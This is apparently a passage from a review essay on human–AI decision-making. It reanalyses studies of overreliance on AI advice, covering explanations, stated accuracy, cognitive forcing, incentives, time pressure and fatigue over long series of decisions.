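Lai and Tan also tested a heatmap that coloured ten words at random. Participants agreed with the AI on 78.7% of the reviews with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one. Both rates were significantly higher than among people who saw only the AI's answer.

That last rate appears only in a chart, but we can estimate it from the accuracy. In a task with two options,

Agreement rate − accuracy = (1 − p) × (2b − 1)

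where p is the AI's accuracy and b is the rate of agreement with its wrong predictions. If people followed wrong predictions at least half the time, and no more often than right ones, the agreement rate without highlights was between 62% and 66%. Random highlights therefore raised it by 7 to 11 points, which is more than half of what the real heatmap achieved.

The real heatmap raised agreement by 5 points more than the random one (p < 0.001), and the researchers conclude that people learned something from the highlighted words. Higher agreement alone does not establish that, because a heatmap of sensible-looking words might just be more persuasive than one that highlights "the" and "of". If people had learned something useful, they should also have become better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

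By this formula, the heatmap seems to have done little to help participants tell right predictions from wrong ones. With 78.7% agreement and 72.5% accuracy, they must have accepted about 79% of the right predictions and 74% of the wrong ones. Accepting 78.7% of the predictions at random would have given 71.2% accuracy, so their judgement about which to accept added only about 1.3 points. The rest of their improvement over unaided people came from agreeing with the AI more often, and always agreeing would have given them 87%.

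People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones in all five conditions that showed the AI's answer, but the difference was significant in only two, the one with the stated accuracy (p < 0.001) and the one with random highlights (p = 0.015). The other three results are weak evidence that people could not tell right predictions from wrong ones, because each condition had only about 210 decisions with a wrong prediction, and a gap of less than about 6 points would usually not be significant. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people shown the stated accuracy were better at choosing which predictions to accept than people shown the heatmap, although the two groups lost about as much by relying on the AI too much or too little overall.

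### An AI that is right half the time

Lai and Tan then told different groups that the AI was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate, without changing its predictions. Agreement with the AI fell only slightly as the stated accuracy went down. Even people who were told 50% followed the AI more, and were significantly more accurate, than people who saw no figure.

An AI that is right half the time on a two-option question gives no information, so participants who believed the stated 50% accuracy should have ignored its predictions. Following them did no harm here because the AI's real accuracy was 87%, but it would have been a mistake if the accuracy had really been 50%.

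When the researchers added that 50% "means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times", agreement fell by about 10% (p < 0.001) and accuracy by about 7% (p = 0.003). With this explanation, neither differed significantly from the results for people who saw no figure. Participants seem to have taken a percentage given without explanation as a sign of quality, whatever its value.

### Advice that people cannot check

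Readers can check the working in an explanation of a sum, but a highlighted word in a hotel review doesn't prove that the review is fake, because genuine guests also write "my". *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) used the same reviews partly because the AI's explanations can't prove that its answer is right, and again gave each person 20. As in the forest task, people need their own knowledge to catch the AI's errors, and the 51.1% suggests that hardly anybody knows what a fake review looks like.

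He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tried to teach people to find the AI's errors. Their 234 participants judged hotel reviews from the same collection, first alone and then with an AI's answer and ten highlighted words. The researchers did not tell them how accurate the AI was. In the training, participants worked through eight more reviews, correcting the highlights and saying whether the AI was right before seeing the answers. To measure the effect of the training, the researchers prepared two equally difficult sets of ten reviews.

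The training made people rely on the AI less, but not more appropriately. The researchers suspect that participants saw the AI's weaknesses too early and underestimated it afterwards. The AI was wrong on four of the eight training reviews, so participants had good reason to think it unreliable.

### Lie detection

Judging whether a person is lying is about as hard as spotting fake reviews. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) summarises meta-analyses in which lay people do no better than chance and police officers do not do significantly better than lay people. People also tend to believe what they are told, which is reasonable in daily life because most statements are true.

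Earlier experiments on AI lie detectors found both too little reliance and almost total reliance. In one by Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021), an algorithm was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust its predictions. In another, by von Schenk and colleagues (2024), participants could choose whether to see the predictions of an algorithm that was 67% accurate. Only a minority chose to see them, and those who did almost always followed them.

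Loconte and colleagues showed 373 people ten short statements each, about events such as an operation or a car accident. Half of the statements were lies. A simulated AI rated each statement from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants rated the statements on the same scale. One group read that the AI was 89% accurate and the other that it was 54% accurate, and the ratings each group saw had the stated accuracy.

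Participants resisted the AI's accusations of lying. When the AI rated a statement as a lie, their answers were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the AI's. When it rated a statement as true, their answers were only 5 points closer to "lie". Their answers also differed more from the AI's when it was more confident, especially when it was confident that someone was lying.

The researchers explain this partly by the social consequences of calling someone a liar. But a tendency to believe people could produce the same pattern even among participants who ignored the AI. Suppose someone answers +25 every time. Their answer is 20 points from the AI's rating whether that rating is +5 or +45, but 30 points from a rating of −5 and 70 points from a rating of −45. For accusations, the gap therefore grows with the AI's confidence, even though this person ignores the AI.

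Participants paid some attention to the AI, since those advised by an accurate AI judged statements much better than those advised by a poor one. The AUC measures how well ratings separate true statements from lies (0.5 is random guessing). People advised by the accurate AI reached an AUC of 0.76, while that AI alone reached 0.90. People advised by the poor AI reached 0.57, which was not significantly better than that AI's own 0.54.

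Overconfidence probably contributed to the loss. Participants compared their own performance with the AI's on a scale from 1 (the AI is better) to 10 (I am better). Even those who knew that the AI was 89% accurate gave an average of 5.95, slightly above the middle of the scale. People who rated themselves higher moved further from the AI's answers. By contrast, about 40% of participants in the hotel study underestimated their scores and 18% overestimated them.

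Chatbots may not correct people's tendency to believe what they are told. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes research in which chatbots called almost every statement true, even when the prompt was meant to make them suspicious. Most of such a chatbot's errors would be lies it accepted as true, and its user would probably accept them too.

### Telling people how good the AI is

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested whether people benefit from knowing an AI's quality. They used transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person and two are lying. The 545 participants each read five transcripts, guessed who was honest, and then saw GPT-4's guesses and could switch to them. The researchers chose the transcripts so that GPT-4 was right on one, two or three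 of the five. Only half of the participants were told this number.

The switching rates in the table are shares of all decisions, including those where the person and the AI already agreed.

| AI's accuracy | People's accuracy before advice | Switched, quality hidden | Switched, quality disclosed | Change in accuracy, hidden | Change in accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
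| 40% | 41% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 37% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

When people did not know the AI's quality, they switched their answers about equally often whether it was good or bad. They expected it to be right on about three of the five transcripts. This was accurate for the best AI but far too high for the worst, which made people significantly less accurate than they had been alone. Telling people the AI's quality removed this loss, mainly because they switched less.

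Disclosing the AI's accuracy worked better here than the "50%" statement did in the hotel study, perhaps because of the wording. Participants read that the AI's accuracy was 20% and that it had been right in "one of the five sets", and a similar count had also helped in the hotel study. Still, people who knew the AI was right only 20% of the time switched to its guess in 14% of decisions, although a random choice among the three contestants would have been right 33% of the time.

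Comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons within a row, because each AI had its own five transcripts. People also did worst on the transcripts that the worst AI got wrong, perhaps because the same misleading answers fooled both.

### AI-written news

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked 87 students in Osaka to estimate what percentage of each news article a human had written. Each student read 30 Japanese articles. Humans wrote ten, GPT-2 (a language model from 2019) wrote ten, and the other ten began with human text and continued with text from GPT-2. After making an estimate, students saw one from either GPT-4 or another participant and could revise their own.

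The researchers scored accuracy as 1 minus the error, so an estimate 30 points off scored 0.70. GPT-4's advice averaged 0.721 and other students' advice averaged 0.719, a tiny but statistically significant difference. Students still gave GPT-4's advice more weight, and this preference was far stronger than the difference in accuracy justified.

The preference did not reduce the students' accuracy. Those with GPT-4's advice improved from 0.703 to 0.734, and those with advice from other students improved from 0.713 to 0.727. Both groups became more accurate than the advice they received, probably because averaging two imperfect estimates cancels some of their errors. These scores are modest, since answering 50% every time would have scored 0.603.

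### Fact-checking, where people can look things up

People who can't tell from a claim's wording whether it is true can still look for evidence, but whether they do seems to depend on what the AI gives them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers checked claims with a language model's explanation or with passages from a search engine. They relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found much the same when people checked AI-generated answers. Explanations and retrieved passages both saved time compared with the full document alone, but explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers and miss more of its errors.

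In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) gave people a language model's verdicts on political headlines. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, yet people became no better at telling true headlines from false. They believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labeled them false, and false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain.

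In a more recent experiment, people rejected most of the wrong advice. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims each. Each claim came with a language model's verdict, its certainty and two documents they could open with a click. The model was wrong on four of the claims. For each claim, participants chose to use the model's verdict or to "do more research". They used the verdict for 73.4% of the claims where it was right and 35.7% of those where it was wrong.

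Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. Neither significantly changed how often people used the AI, but 55% and 57% of participants who saw explanations opened every document, compared with 83% of those who saw none.

Participants accepted wrong advice 36% of the time, much less than the roughly 74% in the hotel study, but the two rates are hard to compare. "Do more research" is an easy way to reject advice because it does not require another answer. The evidence may also have helped, but everyone had access to it, so there is no comparison group to measure its effect. The claims came from professional fact-checkers. A document that contradicts the AI's verdict is also much easier to use than a highlighted pronoun.

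People can also trust their own research too much. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people judge whether statements were true, 30 each in one stage and 40 each in another. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, could search the web, and learned the right answer after each one. The AI was calibrated, so, for example, about 90% of the statements it rated 90% likely to be true were in fact true.

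If x is the AI's probability that a statement is true, someone who follows the AI is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), which is 0.9 when x is either 0.9 or 0.1. This is a simple standard for judging people's reliance on the AI. When the AI was confident, participants were significantly less accurate than this, so they would have done better by following the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether participants distrusted the AI or overrated their own information. Participants gave the AI's estimates about the right weight but gave too much to what they had found or believed themselves. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, though this made their own information only slightly less accurate. Unlike in the hotel study, participants had real information of their own to weigh against the AI's, and their main mistake was underreliance.

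## What do experiments with deliberately planted AI errors show?

Researchers who test a real model can choose which cases to show, but not what kind of mistake the model will make on them. Many therefore use a simulated AI, which is a list of answers that they wrote in advance. They can then decide how often the AI errs, where the errors fall in the series and whether a careful person could notice them. For example, if the AI's route through a maze passes through a wall, anyone who traces it will see the mistake, whereas nobody can say whether a participant should have caught a wrong prediction about a fake hotel review.

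Researchers can also plant a consistent bias in AI advice. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers randomly assigned each man's race and religion, so the same summary could describe a black man to one participant and a white man to another. Participants followed the biased advice when the AI recommended an action, but not when it only flagged the case.

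### Forcing people to think

In the meal task from *To Trust or to Think*, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a replacement from a second list. In a quarter of the questions, the AI failed to recognise the right ingredient and suggested replacing the next highest. Every meal had one ingredient with far more carbohydrates than the rest, so these suggestions were clearly wrong. With a plate of rice, chicken and broccoli, for example, the AI might miss the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli. Participants also saw a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised, so they could have noticed that the rice was missing.

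Some participants saw the advice in an ordinary way, with the expected drop in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour for four possible replacements. A second version added the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The researchers compared these two designs with three "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine for anything that interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a diagnostic time-out. They suspected that people rarely examine each suggestion and instead form a general view of how good the AI is. The three forcing designs were:

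- On demand: participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button, because people may resist advice they did not ask for.
- Update: participants answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer, so that the AI's answer would not anchor theirs.
- Wait: a message said that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds, which gave participants time to form an answer of their own.

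The table shows how often participants found the right ingredient. The second row is calculated from the other two accuracy rows, since the AI was right on 75% of questions.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

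People would have found the ingredient about half the time on their own, but they almost never found it after seeing a wrong AI suggestion with an ordinary explanation. Cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of this loss and significantly reduced overreliance (p = 0.003).

Forcing did not make people more accurate overall, because they also rejected more good advice. In a block of 12 questions, people with forcing got about 0.6 more right on the three questions where the AI was wrong, but about 0.5 fewer right on the other nine. Accepting every AI suggestion would have scored 75%, better than either group did. Forcing also helped less when the researchers counted the whole answer, including the replacement. By that measure, people followed the AI's complete wrong suggestion 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without, which was not a significant difference.

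The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other. But the wrong-advice data came from 221 blocks of questions across five AI designs, or about 44 blocks each, so only a large difference would have been detected. We therefore can't tell whether a 30-second wait works as well as answering first. Most of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used a two-stage design, in which people answer before seeing the advice. If answering first reduces overreliance, those studies will report less of it than people would show if they saw the advice from the start.

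The researchers also report that people least liked the designs that protected them best, but the evidence for this is mixed. On five-point scales, participants rated forcing designs only slightly lower than ordinary explanations for trust (3.72 against 3.91) and for wanting to use the system (3.62 against 3.78), and neither gap was significant. They did find the forcing designs significantly more complex. People who gave higher ratings for trust and preference also did worse when the AI was wrong, but the design may not have caused this, since someone who trusts the AI will accept more of its mistakes in any interface.

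Finally, the researchers split participants by "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys mental effort. They conclude that forcing helped people high in this trait more, and could therefore widen gaps between users. When the advice was wrong, the two groups made similar gains at finding the ingredient, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The gap was clearer for the whole answer, where the high group went from 2% to 11% and the low group from 3% to 6%.

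With ordinary explanations, the people who enjoy thinking followed 77% of the wrong advice and the others followed 50%. Both groups found the right ingredient about equally rarely, so the others weren't more discerning. They gave a different wrong answer more often.

### Is it worth checking the AI?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a choice and not an unavoidable habit. Accepting an answer costs almost no effort. Checking it, or solving the problem alone, takes work, and people do that work only if they expect it to pay off. In simplified form, a person checks when

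(q − p) × b > c

where p is the AI's accuracy, q is the person's accuracy after checking, b is the benefit of a right answer and c is the effort of checking.

On this account, explanations failed in earlier experiments because they barely lowered c. Reading an argument about a law school question takes about as much effort as answering the question. An explanation should reduce overreliance only when it makes checking much easier. The effect of forcing is also consistent with this account, because a 30-second wait makes relying on the AI take longer.

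To test this, the researchers used mazes, whose difficulty they could adjust. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had reached alone in pilot studies. Mazes were easy (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) or hard (50 × 50). When the AI gave a wrong answer, its explanation showed a path that went through a wall.

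Participants were told whether their answers were right during practice, but not afterwards. One group did 30 easy and medium mazes, six of them with wrong advice. The other group did 15 hard mazes, three of them with wrong advice, because hard mazes took much longer. Some participants counted in more than one of the five studies, so the table gives only the number of new people in each, for a total of 731.

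| Study | What the researchers varied | New people | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size of the maze; AI's path highlighted or not shown | 340 | Highlights reduced it in hard mazes |
| 2 | Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right") | 170 | Lower with highlights, in medium and hard mazes |
| 3 | More obvious signs that the path had crossed a wall | 31 | Fell to 0% with the most obvious sign |
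| 4 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer | 114 | Lower with 50 cents |
| 5 | Pay that people would give up to get an explanation | 76 | Not the outcome; people gave up more in medium than easy mazes, and more for highlights than for written directions |

Without explanations, people over-relied more on medium mazes than on easy ones, as the account predicts. Highlights had a large effect in the hard mazes, reducing over-reliance by 1.74. The estimates appear to be log-odds, because some are too large to be percentage points. On that scale, highlights divided the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about 5.7, so a person who accepted half of the wrong answers without highlights would accept about 15% with them.

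The evidence that highlights help only in hard mazes is weaker. The estimate for medium mazes was also positive, at 0.92, and its 95% interval (−0.3 to 2.1) overlaps the one for hard mazes (0.9 to 2.8). The interval for easy mazes (−1.7 to 2.2) allows for a large effect in either direction. For the easy set, the researchers kept only mazes that all six of their test solvers got right, so there was probably little overreliance to reduce.

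Written directions were no better than no explanation, although they contained the same information as the highlighted path. People had to match each word to a step in the maze, which took a lot of effort.

In the third study, the AI's path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. But only 15 people saw this version, with three errors each, and if the true rate of accepting wrong answers were 3%, a sample this small would still show none about a quarter of the time. The explanation is also odd, because an AI that could detect where its path crossed a wall would not have suggested that path. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used "perfect" explanations and that real systems don't provide them.

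### What the bonus can and can't explain

The 50-cent bonus reduced the odds of accepting a wrong answer by a factor of about 2.5. Under the formula, if checking always reveals the right answer and the AI is right 80% of the time, checking earns an extra 20% of the bonus on average, or 10 cents per maze. The basic pay was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute, so each check was worth up to 30 seconds. With the 1-cent bonus, checking earned an extra 0.2 cents, which is worth about half a second.

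By this reasoning, participants in the first three studies had no financial reason to check, because they earned no bonus, yet many checked anyway. The researchers mention that some participants enjoyed the mazes, which counts as a benefit in their framework. But if benefits include enjoyment, stakes and pride in the work, the framework can explain almost any result after the fact.

The fifth study addresses this problem by measuring how much people valued the explanations. Participants chose between doing a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits. The lower offer started at 50 credits and changed after each choice to find the point where the person valued both options equally. People gave up 17 more credits for highlights in medium mazes than in easy ones, and 19 more for highlights than for written directions.

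These sums are small, since 100 credits were worth 10 cents in the medium mazes and 5 cents in the easy ones. The published rule for changing the offer may also contain a misprint, because it is supposed to close in on a person's price but would offer 37.5 credits to someone who had accepted 50 and then 25.

### Two kinds of difficulty

In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 experiment, highlights reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones, which seems to be the opposite of the maze result. The researchers used the biography task with a real model, but chose by hand which of its errors to include. From 30 wrong predictions, they kept only those where most of 12 volunteers, working alone, had not given the model's answer. This made it less likely that participants who agreed with the AI had made the same mistake on their own.

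They defined difficulty by how much unaided people disagree with each other. If a is the share of people who choose the most popular of the five occupations, then

Difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

A biography scores 0.2 if 84% of people give the same answer, 0.7 if only 44% do, and 1 if people are just guessing. The score doesn't depend on whether the most common answer is right, so a biography that leads everyone to the same wrong answer counts as easy.

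The 200 participants first judged nine biographies alone, which gave the researchers their difficulty scores, and then judged 19 with the AI, which was wrong on five. People accepted more wrong predictions as difficulty rose, with or without highlights, but the increase was steeper with highlights (p = 0.039). The published odds ratios suggest that highlights helped people reject wrong predictions below a difficulty of about 0.5 and slightly increased acceptance above it.

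This evidence is fairly thin. Only 14 predictions were wrong, with difficulties from 0.1 to 0.66 and many between 0.4 and 0.5, so the results for easy and hard decisions rest on a few biographies each. When the researchers compared both groups with unaided people, the difference between the groups with and without highlights was not significant at any level of difficulty. The same interaction for accuracy was not significant either (p = 0.118).

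But the two findings can both be right, because "hard" means different things in the two experiments. A hard maze takes a lot of work, but anyone patient enough can find its one answer. A highlighted path removes most of that work, since the person only has to check whether it crosses a wall. A biography is hard when it could describe either a surgeon or a professor, even though it takes no longer to read than an easy one. Highlighting the word "university" isn't enough to tell which.

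| Task | Why it is easy or hard | Can the explanation expose an error? | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze | Little work | Yes, but people hardly need it | None detected |
| Hard maze | A lot of work, one certain answer | Yes, the path crosses a wall | Lower |
| Easy biography | One occupation stands out | Yes, because the person already knows the answer | Lower |
| Hard biography | Several occupations are plausible | No | None, or slightly higher |

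Highlights helped with easy biographies but had no detectable effect on easy mazes. Zhang and colleagues had expected no effect on easy biographies either, because they thought people could make easy decisions without help. But wrong advice misled people even on the easiest biographies, so highlights could still help them avoid mistakes.

A useful test is whether an explanation lets a person find the AI's error with less work than solving the problem themselves. Explanations in the hotel review tasks fail this test, as do most of those for predictions about defendants and borrowers. Some explanations may be persuasive without helping people check the advice, which would fit the studies where explanations raised agreement with wrong advice.

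### Later tests of forcing

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments with tasks in which people could check the AI's explanations. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network of points joined by lines of different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The AI's suggestion came with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The partial explanation forced people to work out the rest themselves. It reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but the full explanation reduced it more. When people can check an explanation, making it harder to use seems to be a mistake.

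Forcing has had less success with text from a language model. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), 34 people each completed eight tasks in which they wrote replies to questions for a company's human resources department. A language model drafted replies from a reference document, and some drafts contained false information. Three forcing designs, called Highlighting, Formulate and Read First, improved the replies in general but did not significantly reduce the harm from the false information.

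Participants also over-relied in a way that isn't possible when choosing from a list. After writing a correct reply, they often added the AI's text to the end, even when the two contradicted each other, and so neither accepted nor rejected the advice. Writing their own answer first was not enough to prevent this, although with only 34 participants, the study could have missed a moderate benefit of forcing people to answer first.

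*Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give to language models, notes that forcing has made automation bias worse in some studies. It mentions "alert fatigue", in which doctors who see too many warnings begin to dismiss them.

A single warning at the start may be a simpler way to reduce the influence of AI errors. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images of tissue with advice from a fictitious AI that made systematic errors, and they kept making the same kind of error after the advice stopped. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments with a similar task, in which warnings reduced how much people picked up the AI's errors. The tissue samples and diseases were also invented, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge.

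### Bonuses, losses and deadlines

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) points out that most attempts to reduce overreliance change the AI or train the user, and ignore what people earn by being right. The maze study suggests that these earnings matter, but another group tried to get the same result and failed. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters without AI help were right 67.3% of the time without a bonus and 68.9% with one (p = 0.30). Raters who had search results and evidence from an AI were right 73.3% of the time without a bonus and 72.4% with one (p = 0.75). The bonus did not significantly reduce overreliance either. The researchers ran the assisted sessions with a bonus a week later, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

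Threatening people with losses did not help either. For *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith had 302 crowdworkers judge 24 hotel reviews each, in a two-stage design. The AI was wrong on half of them. Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules:

- 50 cents for each right answer.
- 50 cents for each right answer, and a loss of 80 cents for each wrong one.
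- 50 cents for each right answer given within 30 seconds.

Under the threat of a loss, participants who saw no explanations abandoned right answers for wrong advice more often, and their relative self-reliance fell by 6%. It fell by 8% among those who read explanations written by ChatGPT. The researchers had expected the threat to make people rely on the AI more appropriately. The deadline had the strongest effect, lowering both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance among people who saw explanations. They took about 20 seconds per review, compared with 30 seconds under the other rules.

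These changes are small compared with the noise. Each person saw four wrong recommendations under each payment rule, and relative self-reliance is calculated only from those where the person had first answered correctly, which leaves about two. In the regression models, the payment rule significantly predicted overall accuracy (p < 0.05) but neither measure of reliance.

The pressure also seems unlikely to have helped. Unaided people are right on about 55% of these reviews, and the AI's advice was no better than chance. Under the second rule, participants had to be right 62% of the time to break even (0.8 ÷ 1.3), which few could expect to manage. The researchers guaranteed everyone $20 an hour, though, so the threat was smaller than it looked. In the maze study, by contrast, participants could earn the bonus by looking harder.

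*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) predicts that time pressure will increase overreliance when people see the advice before answering, but not necessarily when they answer first. Haduong and Smith's participants always answered first, and a deadline still made them less accurate.

Haduong and Smith also measured attitudes to risk in two ways, to see whether cautious people would decide more carefully. A personality questionnaire classed 65% of participants as risk-loving, while choices between gambles classed 70% of the same people as risk-averse. Schmidt and Biessmann concluded that risk-averse people over-rely more, but they measured risk attitudes only with choices between gambles. A questionnaire might have sorted their participants quite differently.

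## Does a long series of decisions cause overreliance?

In most of the experiments described so far, each person made 20 to 50 similar decisions in one sitting. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this format causes some of the overreliance researchers find. Someone who has already read thirty biographies may skim the next one and accept the AI's answer. Many real decisions are one-off, as when a manager considers one applicant for one job, so the person deciding isn't tired from a series of earlier cases.

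Some real work involves long series of decisions, and doctors have a similar worry about it. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it is usually reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift.

If Zhang and colleagues are right, overreliance should rise over a series of decisions and be lower in short sessions. Their experiment tested both predictions.

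### Fifty biographies in ten blocks

Researchers usually calculate one overreliance rate per participant, which hides any change during the series. Zhang and colleagues wanted a rate for each stage of it, so they controlled where the AI's errors fell:

1. They put one wrong prediction in each block of five biographies.
2. They shuffled the order of the blocks, and of the biographies within each block, so that the most deceptive errors would not collect at one end of the series.
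3. For each position in the series, they calculated the share of participants who accepted the wrong prediction in that block.

This gives ten overreliance rates in order, from the first five biographies to the last five.

The participants who did not work in one sitting did one block at a time, waited at least an hour, and then received a link to the next block by WhatsApp, with a reminder if they had not finished it within 24 hours. In both groups, only some people saw the coloured highlights, which made four conditions. The researchers thought people in short sessions might be more alert and so make better use of the highlights.

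### Overreliance rose, but short sessions did not lower it

The table shows the share of wrong predictions that people accepted, calculated from the regression line that Zhang and colleagues fitted to their data.

| Condition | First block | Last block | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sitting, no explanations | 47% | 60% | 53% |
| One sitting, explanations | 47% | 60% | 54% |
| Ten sessions, no explanations | 56% | 51% | 54% |
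| Ten sessions, explanations | 58% | 71% | 64% |

Overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block (p = 0.001) in every condition except the one with ten short sessions and no explanations, where it fell slightly. Agreement with the AI also rose over the series, from about 72% to 82% for people without explanations. People worked faster too, and in one sitting the time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10.

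These trends fit the first prediction, but the second one failed. The researchers report that people in short sessions were on average significantly more overreliant, with a regression coefficient of 10.8 points (p < 0.001). The table shows that this difference comes from the people who saw explanations. Without explanations, the two groups had almost the same average, because the short-session group started higher and then declined.

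The researchers also calculated each participant's overreliance rate and compared the groups. They found no significant effect of session type (p = 0.208), explanations (p = 0.484) or the combination of the two (p = 0.347). The same comparisons for agreement were not significant either.

More overreliance did not necessarily mean worse decisions. Among people who worked in one sitting without explanations, overall agreement with the AI rose by about 11 points and agreement with its wrong predictions by about 13. Since the AI was right on 80% of the biographies, agreement with its right predictions must have risen by about 10 points (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 13 ≈ 11). These people gained about 8 right answers per hundred biographies and lost at most 3, so their accuracy probably rose by at least 5 points. Unaided participants in Liu and colleagues' study were right on only 64% to 68% of similar biographies,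 so following an AI that was right on 80% was a good policy.

### How far to trust the regression

The regression for overreliance uses only 40 numbers, one for each of the ten blocks in each of the four conditions. If the groups were of equal size, each number is the average of about twelve yes-or-no answers, so one person's answer moves it by about 8 percentage points. The rise from the first block to the last, about 13 points, amounts to fewer than two people in twelve.

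If people's true rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, as assumed earlier, chance alone should scatter each of these rates by about 13 points. The published standard error for the trend is about 0.5 points per block, which implies a scatter of about 8 points. The difference may arise because the method gives less weight to outlying values. With a scatter of 13 points, the standard error would be about 0.8 points, and a rise of 1.5 points per block would not quite be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.06).

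The regression is least reliable on the effect of short sessions. It treats the 40 numbers as independent, but the same dozen people supplied all ten numbers in a condition. If one group happened to include a few very trusting people, all ten of its numbers would be high, and the regression would count them as ten separate pieces of evidence. The analysis by participant avoids this mistake, which probably explains why it gives p = 0.208 where the regression gives p < 0.001. But with only 47 people, the two types of session would have had to differ by about 14 points for that analysis to find a significant difference.

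The researchers also added interaction terms to their models where the data seemed to justify them, which makes small p-values easier to get. They warn that the different trend in the short-session group without explanations should be read cautiously because the sample was small and the data noisy.

According to the abstract, the experiment gave indications that findings of overreliance "might indeed be favored by common study designs". The rising trend offers some support for this, but the direct comparison between a common design and an alternative offers none. According to the paper's discussion, which is more cautious, the cause of the rise remains unclear.

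The comparison also had practical problems. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the researchers doubt that the short sessions were less tiring. People in the short-session group took about twice as long per biography, perhaps because they were reading on their phones. Because everyone made 50 decisions, the experiment tested whether spreading out a long series helps, but not whether a person who makes only five decisions relies on the AI less than one who makes 50.

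### Four explanations for a rising trend

Even if the rise is real, fatigue is only one possible cause. Zhang and colleagues point out that people might come to trust the AI simply because they get used to it. People might also learn how accurate the AI is and sensibly follow it more, or get quicker with practice. Practice would explain the falling times without any loss of care, but it should also make people better at the task and so lower overreliance, unless they use their experience to skip the reading.

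The timing of the rise could help to tell these apart. Fatigue should have its largest effect late in the series, while learning should happen mostly at the start. The standard formula for learning a success rate, which Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use as a benchmark, shows why:

Expected accuracy = (S × p + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

Here p is the accuracy a person expects at the start, S is how firmly they expect it (measured as a number of imaginary earlier cases), and c and f are the numbers of right and wrong answers they have seen. Suppose someone expects 60% accuracy with S = 10. If the AI is right on eight of the first ten decisions, they should then expect (6 + 8) ÷ 20 = 70%. If it is right on 40 of 50, they should expect (6 + 40) ÷ 60 = 77%. More than half of this increase comes in the first ten decisions. Zhang and colleagues' ten rates are too noisy to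 show whether they rose in the same way.

### Do tired people accept more wrong advice?

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested fatigue much more directly in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, by keeping 36 military personnel awake for more than 24 hours. The participants, who were trained in the task, searched sonar images of the sea floor for dangerous objects in four sessions, starting at 7 am, 6 pm, half past midnight and 7 am the next day. In three of the sessions, a system circled possible targets, and participants accepted or rejected each circle. The system sometimes circled harmless objects, and its error rate stayed the same throughout.

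| | Rested session | Half past midnight | 7 am next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cues accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Right cues rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Time on the task | 103 minutes | 84 minutes | 73 minutes |

By the end, participants rated their sleepiness at about 8 on a nine-point scale. They also worked faster, as Zhang and colleagues' participants did, but they did not accept more wrong cues, and their trust in the system fell.

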